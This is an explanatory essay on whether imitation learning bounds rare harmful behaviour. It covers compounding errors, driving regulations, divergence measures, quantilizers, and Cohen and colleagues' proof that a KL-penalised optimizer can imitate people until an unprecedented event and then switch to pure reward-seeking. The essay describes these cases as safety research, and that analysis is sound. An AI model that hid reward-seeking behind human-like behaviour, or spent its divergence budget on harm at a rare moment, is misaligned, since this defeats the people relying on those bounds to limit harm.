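3. In the worst case, every step from then on costs 1. There are at most T of them, so the error adds at most T to the total cost.
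4. Adding up over all the steps, the expected extra cost is at most ε₁T + ε₂T + … + ε_T·T = T × Tε = T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000. Each step adds a loss of at most 1, so the total over 1,000 steps can't exceed 1,000 anyway, and the bound rules nothing out. At 20 actions a second, 1,000 steps take 50 seconds. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for even a minute of play by an agent that matches people 99.9 percent of the time on human data.

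Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems reach this bound, even though it looks very pessimistic. For example, a builder might always take a wrong turn at the first step of a 1,000-step game but act correctly in every later situation people get into. Its average error rate on human data would be one in 1,000, yet it could spend the whole game off course. Errors spread evenly over time can also do a lot of damage. Ross and colleagues describe an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using its own last prediction as input. One slip makes everything after it wrong until another slip cancels it. With an error rate of one in 1,000 over 1,000 steps, the formula for this example gives about 284 mistakes. An agent that recovered at once from every slip would make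 about one.

So an agent could make one mistake or 1,000 and get the same score on human recordings. A score based on simulations, such as Waymo's, includes the agent's own mistakes, but only as far as they develop in eight seconds.

An error does less harm if someone could recover from it. Ross and colleagues show that if one wrong action adds at most u to the total loss when the demonstrator takes over afterward, the agent's extra loss is at most uTε, which grows in proportion to T instead of T². When the builder falls into a courtyard, u is small because it can climb out, but u is larger when it wrecks a house, because it can't easily undo the damage.

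However, ε must now be the error rate in situations the agent itself gets into. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger to collect the data needed to lower this rate, and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. The agent plays, the demonstrator supplies the right action for each situation the agent reached, and the developer adds these answers to the data and trains again. A company that trains on web video can't do this with the video alone, because the people in it aren't available to say what the agent should have done.

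The bound also assumes that the agent restarts after T steps. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) compares this to giving a driving agent a new car every time it crashes. If an agent wrecks a neighbor's house in a shared building game, the house stays wrecked. The paper also presents an imitator that works without restarts, with a theorem about unlikely events, but this imitator sometimes has to hand control back to the demonstrator.

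### When errors grow with time and when they don't

The T²ε bound starts from an error rate per step, whatever training produced it. Dylan Foster and colleagues took a different approach in 2024 and asked how far off a whole sequence of actions would be after training on n recorded sequences. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result. Suppose training chooses from a finite set of |Π| candidate policies, one of which matches the demonstrators exactly, and uses the −log π(a) penalty. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

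D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here D is the Hellinger distance between the agent's sequences and the demonstrators', which is zero when the two have the same distribution. The length T does not appear because the penalties for each step of a recording add up to the penalty for the whole sequence, so training already favors policies whose complete sequences resemble the demonstrators'. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.01, D is at most about 0.06. The probability of any event can therefore differ by at most about six percentage points between the agent and the demonstrators, which is a useful limit for common events but not much use for very rare ones.

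The result is consistent with the older bound because it fixes the number of complete recordings, and longer recordings contain more steps to learn from. The total penalty can still grow in proportion to T, because each extra step can add to it.

However, the builder is unlikely to meet the conditions. A player may remember who built the house next door, while the builder sees only recent frames. In that case, no policy available to the builder could match people exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors can then grow with T again, and that no training method that just adds up a loss for each step can avoid this growth in general. Other methods can avoid it, but they take far too much computing to be practical. In experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), cloning errors also grew strongly with time when the learner could not observe everything relevant. Earlier experiments that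 met Foster's conditions had found little growth.

Wrong labels are another problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives an example in which the demonstrator never takes a certain action, but corrupted labels sometimes record it. An agent that takes this action slightly too often then fits the labels almost as well as a perfect copy. Training doesn't remove the error, which adds up over time. The errors in VPT's inferred labels weren't random in the way the example assumes, but labels that sometimes wrongly show a player hitting a wall could hide the same fault in the builder.

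Errors can grow much faster if actions are continuous, as with steering angles or fine mouse movements. A copy will almost never choose exactly the same number as the demonstrator, so the rate of exact matches is not a useful starting point. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error in use can then exceed the error on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a deviation that grows by 10 percent a step is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps, or five seconds of play.

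This can happen even in stable systems, where the effect of a small push dies away by itself. In the proof, the recordings fit two possible systems, and the corrections that keep one steady make the other unstable. Whichever corrections the agent learns, its small errors will grow in one of the two. An agent that did nothing would be safe in both but would be a bad imitator. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system built this way, doing nothing eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

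The theorem covers agents whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and have at most a fixed amount of randomness. Other designs, or demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations, can avoid the problem. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in every case.

One of these designs is action chunking, in which the agent chooses several actions at once and carries them out before choosing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes it as a remedy, along with collecting demonstrations that cover a deliberately wider range of situations. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested robot policies on 90 simulated tasks and found that a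 policy could match action chunking by choosing one action at a time from an observation several steps old. Acting on old observations delays the agent's reaction to a rare situation. If the builder chose 20 actions at a time, it would go a full second without reacting to anything new.

Another option is to sort continuous movements into a fixed set of choices. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that the resulting errors grow only polynomially (like a power of T) if the system is stable and the policy is smooth enough. They also warn that a learned set of choices can look accurate on the demonstrator's data and still lead to large losses in use. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, similarly finds that the same prediction error in robots leads to different risks of failure depending on how stiffly the controller corrects the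 robot's position. Choosing controller settings by prediction error alone can therefore favor the riskier ones.

These theorems describe what can happen in specially constructed cases, and real agents often do much better. For an agent that makes mistakes at 5 percent of steps, the T²ε bound no longer rules anything out after 20 steps, or one second of Minecraft. VPT got many of its labels wrong and still played for an hour at a time, so it must have recovered from most of its slips. A developer can also measure directly how errors grow. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) describes a test that changes one action by about the policy's usual error, replays the remaining actions unchanged, and tracks how far the outcome drifts. Running this test in many places would show where a small slip by the builder does harm.

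### Selected situations

Past data are a guide to how often a situation will occur only if whatever produced it in the past keeps operating in the same way. Let f(s) be the probability that the agent fails in situation s, p(s) the share of past situations that were s, and q(s) the share in future use. The two average failure rates are

past: Σ p(s) f(s)  future: Σ q(s) f(s)

If no situation becomes more than ten times as common, the failure rate can't rise more than tenfold. But if p(s) was zero and somebody makes s happen, no multiple of the past failure rate limits the new one.

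A change of use can do this without anyone meaning harm. Suppose the company makes the builder a caretaker in a crowded city, where it is always beside somebody else's building. It used to make one 36-second visit every ten hours, and now it makes the equivalent of 100 an hour. Even if it wrecks only one building in 1,000 visits, as people do, it will wreck one every ten hours instead of every 10,000. Human caretakers would presumably be more careful than ordinary players, but the builder learned from ordinary players. Cohen and colleagues observe that the usual practice of training an agent and then deploying it assumes this kind of shift won't happen. A developer can at least correct for it by measuring how the agent spends its time in the new job.

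An optimizer can make rare situations and actions common, because it selects the ones that score well. A planning program might draw 1,000 plans from the builder and carry out whichever would gather the most stone. If each plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking apart the neighbor's house, and such plans always score highest, the program will choose one about 63 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Baker and colleagues' cloned agent got no further than a crafting table, but learned to make diamond tools after they trained it with rewards. Tests of the agent before that training would have contained almost nothing about how it behaved at that later stage of the game.

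An opponent is harder to plan for because they can respond to what the developer does. The 70,000 hours of recordings may contain no cellars, but a player who discovers that a walled-in builder digs through the house next door can wall it in 50 times a day. The player can discover this by trying things until one works, without understanding why it does, and a developer can run the same kind of search before release. Measuring how often cellars come up after release won't help for long, because if the developer trains the builder to wait quietly in cellars, the player can try dropping it down a well.

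## What "bounded" means, and whether people are bounded in rare situations

Before a developer can assure other players that the builder is safe in cellars and wells, the developer has to decide what to promise. An agent is bounded if it has a stated upper limit on how often it does a named kind of act, or on how much harm the act causes. Such a limit can take three forms, which are easy to confuse:

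1. (Absolute) The probability of the act is below a stated number. For example, the builder wrecks at most one building in 10,000 hours of play.
2. (Relative) The agent does the act at most k times as often as people do. People wreck a building on one visit in 1,000, so with k = 2 the builder may do so on two.
3. (Situation by situation) For each situation on a list, the probability of the act is below a number set for that situation. For example, the builder wrecks the house next door at most once in 10,000 times when somebody bricks it into a cellar.

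The original 2022 text of the European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles uses all three. Its suggested limit is one death per ten million hours of operation. Manufacturers should also consider data on competently and carefully driven ordinary vehicles. The regulation also sets thresholds for particular traffic situations. In towns, for example, a vehicle traveling at up to 60 km/h must not hit a pedestrian who walks into its path in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hid the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h, which limits the harm from a collision but not its probability.

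Converting a relative bound into an absolute one requires measuring the human rate. A developer who watched 300 visits and saw no wrecked buildings could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that people wreck a building on fewer than about one visit in 100. A bound of "at most twice the human rate" would then guarantee only that the agent wrecks a building on no more than about two visits in 100, which is 20 times the true human rate.

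A situation-by-situation bound covers only the situations on its list. Suppose the builder stays below 1 in 10,000 in every listed situation, but 2 percent of the situations it meets are not on the list. Nothing limits what it does in those, so the overall limit is 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02, or about 2 percent. The European regulation is meant to shrink the unlisted part by requiring manufacturers to generate further critical scenarios, including ones with values that no database contains. It also requires the vehicle to stop safely when it leaves the conditions its manufacturer designed it for, such as a certain kind of road or weather.

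One large advantage of limits tied to situations is that they still hold when an agent's use changes. When the builder became a caretaker, it made many more visits but behaved the same way on each, so it would have broken a limit per hour but not a limit per visit.

### Boundedness and predictability

An agent is predictable if an informed observer can forecast what it will do in a given situation. An agent can be predictable without being bounded, and vice versa.

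Suppose the builder always digs out of a cellar through the neighbor's house. Anyone who has seen this a few times can reliably predict that it will wreck the house. Now suppose instead that the builder designs a new house every day in a style nobody can guess, but the game's software stops it from touching any block outside its own plot. Observers can predict very little about the new house, but the builder can't damage the neighbors' houses.

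Predictability is still useful, because people can plan around an agent they understand. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires lane changes to be "predictable and manageable" for other vehicles. But predictability also helps anyone who wants to misuse the agent, such as a player who wants a builder to destroy the neighbor's house.

### How people behave in driving emergencies

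The safety argument for imitation depends on people rarely doing the harmful act, even in the rare situations the agent will meet. Driving is one of the few activities where we can check this against a large number of records.

On average, people drive very safely. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the US rate for 2023 as 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, or one death in about 79 million miles. At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, that would be one death in 2.6 million hours. The European Union's suggested limit is about a quarter of this rate, although it is based on European accident data, which also cover buses and trucks.

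This average has the same flaw as a human-likeness score, since nearly all of those miles are uneventful. The safety argument depends on how often people fail once something has gone wrong. Li and colleagues say that SHRP2, an American study of everyday driving, recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes. Elsewhere they put the crashes at 1,000 to 2,000, most of them minor, over millions of miles. These figures are too rough for a precise rate, but they suggest that something like one dangerous moment in ten ended in a crash.

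That probably makes people look worse than they are, because an event counts as a near-crash only if the driver barely escaped, which leaves out hazards that drivers dealt with early. Li and colleagues also note that countless encounters in which two vehicles are less than 1.5 seconds from colliding end safely. Even so, one in ten is much more often than "almost never".

People also react to the same danger in different ways. When an obstacle suddenly appears, some drivers brake hard, others swerve, and some freeze. Skill, attention and the surrounding traffic all affect their reaction. An AI that copied human drivers perfectly would sometimes freeze too.

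Much of people's good record probably comes from avoiding emergencies. A defensive driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down before a child runs after it. But an imitation agent's small errors can put it into situations that people avoid. If an agent handled every emergency as well as people do but got into ten times as many, it would crash ten times as often.

### Who appears in the recordings

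Demonstration data contain few emergencies, mainly because emergencies are rare. At the US rate of traffic deaths, the 574 hours of recordings behind Waymo's data set have about a 1 in 4,600 chance of including one.

Crash records don't fill the gap. Li and colleagues report that police records miss 30 to 40 percent of minor or non-injury crashes. The records give basic facts such as the time and place, but an imitation agent would need to know what the driver saw and did in the last few seconds before the crash. Many events lack complete data even in SHRP2, which filmed and measured its drivers. Simulators tuned to match crash statistics can supply more examples, but somebody still has to decide how the simulated drivers react.

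Recorded emergencies also come from an unrepresentative group of people. Suppose one driver in ten is careless, and careless drivers get into emergencies 20 times as often as careful ones. Careless drivers then account for a tenth of ordinary driving but about 69 percent of emergencies. An agent trained on these recordings would learn to handle emergencies mostly from careless drivers, even though it would learn ordinary skills such as lane following mostly from careful ones.

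If some demonstrators are malicious, an agent that copies them can become much more likely to wreck a building once it has wrecked one. Suppose one player in 200 is a vandal who wrecks a building on one visit in five, and nobody else ever does. That again averages one visit in 1,000 across all players, and a good copy would start out at the same rate. But suppose the builder does wreck a building, and the rubble is still visible in its recent frames when it reaches the next house. In the training video, only vandals wreck buildings, so a player who has just wrecked one has a one-in-five chance of wrecking the next. The builder's rate therefore jumps by a factor of 200, not out of malice but because it is continuing the kind of recording it appears to be in.

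A developer could delete the vandals' recordings to remove the bad examples, but this may also remove most of the footage of players standing in rubble. The builder would then have to guess what to do there.

### The competent and careful human driver

Regulators who compare automated cars with people have chosen a competent driver as the standard, rather than an average one. UN Regulation 157 uses a "competent and careful human driver" and includes two mathematical models of how such a driver responds when, for example, another car cuts in. The models sort dangerous situations into those where a competent driver could have prevented a crash and those where nobody could. The automated system must avoid the crash in the preventable cases but only has to reduce its severity in the others. Waymo similarly compares its cars with a model of a driver who is always attentive.

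Both UN models work from distances and speeds. One assumes that the driver either does nothing or brakes fully, while the other also includes the gentle early braking of a defensive driver. Neither closely matched real drivers. When researchers applied the models to recorded near-crashes in which a car had cut in, one generally reacted later than the human drivers, and the other reacted much earlier.

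The regulation also contains a rule for cut-ins that doesn't need a model of a person. The automated car must avoid hitting a slower car that moves into its lane if the time to collision is greater than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. The time to collision is how long the cars would take to touch if neither changed speed. Braking at 6 m/s² removes a speed difference of v over a closing distance of v²/(2 × 6), and at speed v the cars would cover that distance in v/(2 × 6) seconds. The remaining 0.35 seconds allow for delay. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.74 seconds.

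The European Union's version is slightly stricter. It assumes the vehicle needs 0.1 seconds to start braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking force. At 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. The same regulation assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds for other drivers who have to slow down when an automated vehicle turns into their path. That is a cautious planning figure, not a measurement of alert drivers. But a person who reacted that slowly and then braked at 6 m/s² would need about 2.9 seconds to avoid the cut-in, so the vehicle has to avoid some crashes that this person could not avoid by braking.

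The newest UN rules keep the human standard but make it less specific. In June 2026, a UN forum approved a package, including UN Regulation 185, that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The January draft required an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A meeting report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) says the new rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks and more on monitoring after release and on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe.

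Manufacturers will therefore have to work out for themselves how well a competent and careful driver would do. A proposed text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have them explain how they determined this, without presuming that any one method is best. It also calls for data on driver populations to be selected and processed appropriately. The guidance is still a draft and could be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

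In effect, this is a relative bound with k = 1, but it uses a select group of people for comparison. In the example with one careless driver in ten, the whole population has 2.9 times as many emergencies per driver as the careful majority. A perfect copy of that population would be as safe as people are on average but would fail the UN standard.

### Situations no person has faced

If nobody in the 70,000 hours of video is bricked into a cellar, the builder has no human rate to match for that event, and "at most twice as often as people" has no definite meaning. Cohen and Hutter face the same difficulty in the case of an imitator that gains control over humanity.

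A defender of imitation can reply that people don't need precedents, because they apply shared norms to new situations, and other people can usually tell what those norms imply. Nearly any player would say that somebody trapped in a cellar should dig up through the ceiling, or call for help, before going through a neighbor's living room. If informed people agree about this, we can use their judgment in place of the missing record of what people do in that situation.

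Lawmakers already reason this way. When an automated vehicle can't avoid putting one life or another at risk, the European regulation forbids it from weighing people by personal characteristics or ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. These rules could hardly have come from crash records, because drivers in such emergencies seldom have time for a deliberate choice.

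This seems right about what is acceptable, but a bound also needs a number, and asking people for their judgments is a poor way to show that a probability is small. If a developer asked 100 randomly chosen players what they would do in the cellar and none chose to wreck the house, up to 3 percent of all players might still choose it (at 95 percent confidence). To lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, the developer would need to ask about 3,000 players and have none of them choose it. The answers would also show only what people expect to do, and presumably few drivers expect to freeze.

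Norms differ between groups, too. Some groups of players treat raiding as part of the game, and the proposed UN guidance would have manufacturers account for national differences. The larger problem is that a sound judgment about people isn't by itself evidence about the builder. People know that the house belongs to somebody, but the builder may have learned only that the same button breaks every wall. A developer can use shared norms to set a limit for the cellar, but still has to test how the builder behaves in one.

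### A million copies of one policy

Even a correct bound on one agent can mislead when the agent has many copies. Suppose an update to the game traps a million people next to their neighbors' houses at the same moment. If each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrecking the house, they will almost certainly wreck between 900 and 1,100 houses.

Suppose a million builders take their place, all running the same policy, which always wrecks the house in one type of situation out of 1,000 and never does in the other 999. If each type is equally likely, the policy wrecks 1 house in 1,000 on average, the same rate as people. But the update puts every builder into the same type of situation, so they will wreck either no houses or a million, though the expected number is still 1,000.

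Sharing a policy doesn't always have this effect. If each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrecking the house, whatever the situation, a million copies will do about as much damage as a million people. The danger comes from errors that depend on the situation, such as mistaking a certain kind of wall for rock.

A limit on average deaths has the same weakness. A million vehicles running day and night at the European Union's suggested limit would kill about 876 people a year. A fleet that killed 876 people in a single hour and nobody for the rest of the year would have the same average. Ruling that out requires a separate limit on how many copies can fail at once.

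People's errors aren't fully independent either. Li and colleagues point out that one car braking suddenly in a tightly packed line can cause a pile-up, and shared norms make people act alike. But some drivers brake while others swerve or freeze, so a million of them are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

Copies have an advantage over people when their failures come one at a time. The European regulation requires a vehicle's records to identify the software version running at each recorded event, so the manufacturer can learn from one vehicle's failure that every other vehicle with that version may fail the same way. It can then correct them all with one update, which nobody can do for a million human drivers. The update is little help if every copy fails in the same hour, or if the player who discovered the cellar trick posts it online before the developer hears about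 it.

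## What a small divergence from human behavior implies about rare events

A developer who can't count on an update arriving in time needs to know before release how often the builder will do something terrible. The evidence available then is usually a measure of how close the builder's behavior is to people's. The Transfer premise of the safety argument is that if the two are close, acts that are rare in people will also be rare in the builder. Whether that is true depends mostly on which measure of closeness the developer uses.

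Suppose that human players flatten a whole town in one session of play in a billion. By some measures, an agent can be within 0.01 of human behavior and still flatten a town in one session in 100. By another measure, an agent can be much further from human behavior and still be limited to at most two such sessions in a billion.

### Four measures of closeness

Let H(x) be the probability that people produce session x, from the first action to the last, and let A(x) be the probability that the agent produces it.

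1. (Total variation distance) The largest difference between A and H in the probability of any event.
2. (Forward KL) Σ H(x) log(H(x)/A(x)), which averages the log ratio over the sessions people produce.
3. (Reverse KL) Σ A(x) log(A(x)/H(x)), which averages the log ratio over the sessions the agent produces.
4. (Largest ratio) The largest value of A divided by H for any event. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, call its logarithm the max divergence.

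With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat.

Total variation distance is the easiest to apply. If it is 0.01, the agent's probability of E can exceed people's by at most 0.01, so the agent could flatten a town in up to about 1 percent of sessions. This limit would be practically the same if people never flattened towns.

For the two KL divergences, sort all sessions into those with E and those without. Sorting can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, so if the full divergence is at most 0.01, the divergence between the two groups is too. Let q be the human probability of E (one in a billion) and p the agent's. A forward KL of 0.01 then requires

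q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ 0.01

The first term hardly matters because q is so small. The rest is very close to −log(1 − p), so p can be as high as 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1 percent. An agent can reach this limit by behaving exactly like people in 99 percent of sessions and destroying a town in the others. Every human session is then at least 99 percent as probable for the agent as for people, which keeps the forward KL to about 0.01.

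For reverse KL, the agent's own probabilities do the weighting:

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ 0.01

At p = 0.0008, the first term is 0.0109 and the second is −0.0008, which adds up to slightly more than 0.01. The limit is therefore about 0.08 percent, which is much lower than 1 percent but still about 800,000 times the human rate. The limit is this far above the human rate because of the logarithm. Even if people flattened towns a million times more rarely, the limit would only fall to about 0.04 percent.

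A cap on the ratio between an event's probability for the agent and its probability for people directly limits how often the agent does E, destroying a town. If the cap is two and people destroy a town in one session in a billion, the agent does so in at most two sessions in a billion.

| Measure | Value | Highest probability of E | Towns flattened in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | about 1% | 10,000 |
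| Forward KL | 0.01 nats | about 1% | 10,000 |
| Reverse KL | 0.01 nats | about 0.08% | 800 |
| Largest ratio | 2 | 0.0000002% | 0.002 |

Training is unlikely to produce a worst case like an agent that plays perfectly for 99 sessions and destroys a town in the hundredth. But such an agent can have the same small divergence as a safe one, so a developer can't offer that divergence alone as proof of safety.

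An agent with a ratio of 2 can also be much less like people than the other agents in the table. For example, it might never do half of what people do, and do the other half twice as often. Its total variation distance would be 0.5 and its forward KL infinite, so it would probably get a poor human-likeness score. Yet the limit on E for this agent is about 400,000 times lower than the limit from a reverse KL of 0.01.

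A limit on the probability of disasters may not limit the average harm they do. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of more extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose people destroy at least a million blocks in one session in 10¹², and at least a billion in one session in 10¹⁸. An agent that destroyed a million blocks in one session in 100,000 would average ten blocks a session from these disasters, with a reverse KL of about 0.00015. If it instead destroyed a billion blocks in one session in 100 million, the average would still be ten, but the reverse KL would be nearly 700 times smaller. As disasters get larger and rarer, the divergence can shrink toward zero while the average damage stays the same.

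Reverse KL limits astronomically improbable outcomes more strongly. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that would score highly with a reward model, a program that rates a language model's answers. The highest-scoring string they found had a probability of about e^(−1340) under the original language model. Producing it in just 1 percent of answers would add 13.35 nats of divergence. The reward models they tested also seemed not to be heavy-tailed, though they warn that future ones could be.

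### Long sessions

Developers often report divergence per step, which makes it look small. The reverse KL of a whole session is the expected sum of the reverse KL at each step. At 20 actions a second, a session of about 14 hours has a million steps, so 0.00001 nats per step adds up to 10 nats. Replacing 0.01 with 10 in the formula for reverse KL gives p = 0.52. The agent could therefore flatten a town in about half of all sessions, while people do so in one in a billion.

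The agent could match people exactly at 999,999 steps and diverge by all 10 nats at the remaining one, instead of diverging slightly at every step.

A total variation distance of 0.00001 per step gives no limit over a million-step session, because the distances can add up to more than 1, the maximum possible. Probability ratios multiply across steps, so a cap of 1.00001 per step compounds to about 22,000 for the session, which allows E in about two sessions in 100,000. A cap of 2 per step compounds to 2^1,000,000, which also gives no limit.

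### What imitation training minimizes

The −log π(a) penalty used in behavioral cloning estimates forward KL plus a constant, which is the unpredictability of people themselves. At the fork where 70 percent of players turn left, even a perfect copy has an average penalty of 0.61. If a developer measures 0.62, the forward KL could be 0.01, but the developer would have to know how often people turn left to work that out. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that KL divergence can't in general be estimated from data for this reason, although the penalty is an upper bound on forward KL.

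Forward KL is also much more sensitive to human behavior that an agent omits than to behavior it adds. Suppose a developer trains an agent on 300 visits to other players' buildings, and nobody wrecks one. The policy that fits these visits best never wrecks a building. But people wreck a building in one of every 1,000 visits, so the forward KL is infinite. An agent that flattens a town in 1 percent of sessions but otherwise acts like people has a forward KL of only 0.01, so by this measure it is closer to people than the agent that never does any damage. Chen and colleagues use the same calculation, though not this example, to show that a model can be useful even when its forward KL is enormous.

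Their main result also concerns omissions. If the forward KL is D, then behavior that is at least N times rarer in the agent than in people accounts for at most D/log(N/e) of human behavior, for any N of at least e. With D = 0.01 and N = 1,000, the bound is 0.17 percent. So an imitation agent will reproduce nearly all human behavior at a tolerable rate, which helps a developer who plans to draw many answers and keep the best. They prove that training can keep such omissions rare even in long sequences, where forward KL grows with length. For safety, a developer needs the opposite guarantee, that there is nothing the agent does much more often than people do.

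Cao and Xie note that guarantees based on the −log π(a) penalty become trivial for continuous actions unless the developer sorts the actions into a finite set of choices.

Scores based on summary statistics limit rare events even less. If E leaves a statistic unchanged, the agent could cause E in every session and still match people perfectly on that statistic. Even if an event does change the statistic, a close match may still allow it to happen fairly often. For example, the simulator CAT-K's Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.0102 for speed would allow its cars to drive at speeds no person ever reaches in about one of every 3,300 moments.

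### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that caps the ratio, which she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her paper, written for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the agent's goal, keeps the best-ranked ones that together make up a fraction f of the probability, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

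The actions it keeps have a total probability of f, so it divides each action's probability by f to make the total 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/f times as probable as before, as the formula in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows. If the builder chooses whole sessions from the top half of human play, it flattens a town in at most two sessions in a billion. Choosing from the top tenth raises that limit to ten in a billion. The average amount of any harm is also at most 1/f times what it is in human play, even for harms the designer forgot to count. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this limit on harm does better at the goal.

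The limit is useful only if the base distribution seldom causes those harms. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this when the base distribution is a human teacher's behavior. Teachers may forget some possible failures when they write down a goal, but they shouldn't forget mistakes they often make themselves.

Staying close to human behavior makes a quantilizer safer but much less capable. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a model of ordinary human behavior is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because people are unlikely to do either. Asking the model to imitate an unusually capable person makes both more likely.

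Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when they have to choose repeatedly. Suppose flattening a town takes nine separate decisions, and people make the destructive choice one time in ten at each, so they flatten a town one time in a billion. If the destructive choice always ranks highest, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth at every decision will make it every time. It is only ten times as likely as a person to make the destructive choice at each decision, but a billion times as likely to flatten the town. To keep the limit at ten in a billion, the quantilizer has to choose among complete plans.

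### When the agent stays close to an imitator instead of to people

In practice, the base distribution is usually an agent trained to imitate people, and during reinforcement learning developers penalize the reverse KL from the new agent to that imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al.) examines how close this penalty keeps the new agent to the people the imitator copied.

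A developer can make the KL from people to the imitator small through training, and the KL from the new agent to the imitator small through the penalty. The KL from the new agent to people can still be large, because KL divergence doesn't work like ordinary distance, where two points close to a third can't be far from each other. Suppose people never flatten towns, the imitator does so in 0.5 percent of sessions, and the new agent copies the imitator exactly. The KL from people to the imitator is about 0.005, and the KL from the new agent to the imitator is zero. But the KL from the new agent to people is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what people never do.

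This example depends on the imitator having a bad habit, but the paper's main theorem applies even to an ideal imitator, which treats every computer program as a possible explanation of how people behave. It gives each program an initial weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then shifts weight toward programs that have predicted the recorded actions well, and averages the programs' predictions using these weights. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no real computer can run it.

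Now suppose something happens for the first time that is easy to describe, such as somebody bricking the builder into a cellar. The proof goes like this:

1. For every program that predicts people, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until the cellar, and from then on predicts whatever actions would earn the most reward.
2. The extra code has to describe the cellar, the reward and a search for rewarding actions. It doesn't have to list the actions, so it can be short. Call its length Δ bits.
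3. Each longer program therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
4. Until the cellar, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of recorded play changes their relative weights.
5. When the cellar comes, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that seek reward. The imitator therefore gives any series of reward-seeking actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that a pure reward-seeker would.
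6. The log ratio between the reward-seeker and the imitator is then never more than Δ log 2, so the reverse KL is at most 0.69Δ nats.

If the extra code takes 1,000 bits (125 bytes), the builder can switch to pure reward-seeking with a total divergence of 693 nats. Over a million steps, this averages less than 0.0007 nats a step. The total doesn't depend on how careful the demonstrators were or how many hours of their behavior the imitator was trained on.

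As data accumulates, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. The complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. This is because a description as short as "step 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10" can pick out a step that is still ahead, however long the builder has been running. A patient agent can copy people until such a step, keeping its whole KL budget, and then use it. Cohen and colleagues compare the continued supply of unprecedented events with the experience of self-driving car developers, who keep running into unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

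This theorem gives little reason to worry about an agent that only imitates. Such an agent would follow the reward-seeking programs with a probability that could be as low as 2^(−1000), which in practice means never. The same goes for a quantilizer that at most doubled that probability. The danger comes from an optimizer that looks for the actions those programs would take and has enough KL budget to make them common.

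Cohen and colleagues show that total variation is a much worse constraint than KL, so they don't recommend replacing KL with it. An optimizer limited by total variation moves probability only onto actions that maximize reward, even when its base model copies people perfectly. A finite reverse KL at least prevents the optimizer from taking actions that have zero probability under the base model. Their remedy builds on the imitator that asks a person for help.

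### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in a real system, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator the agent had to stay close to. After each student reply, a second program rated how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

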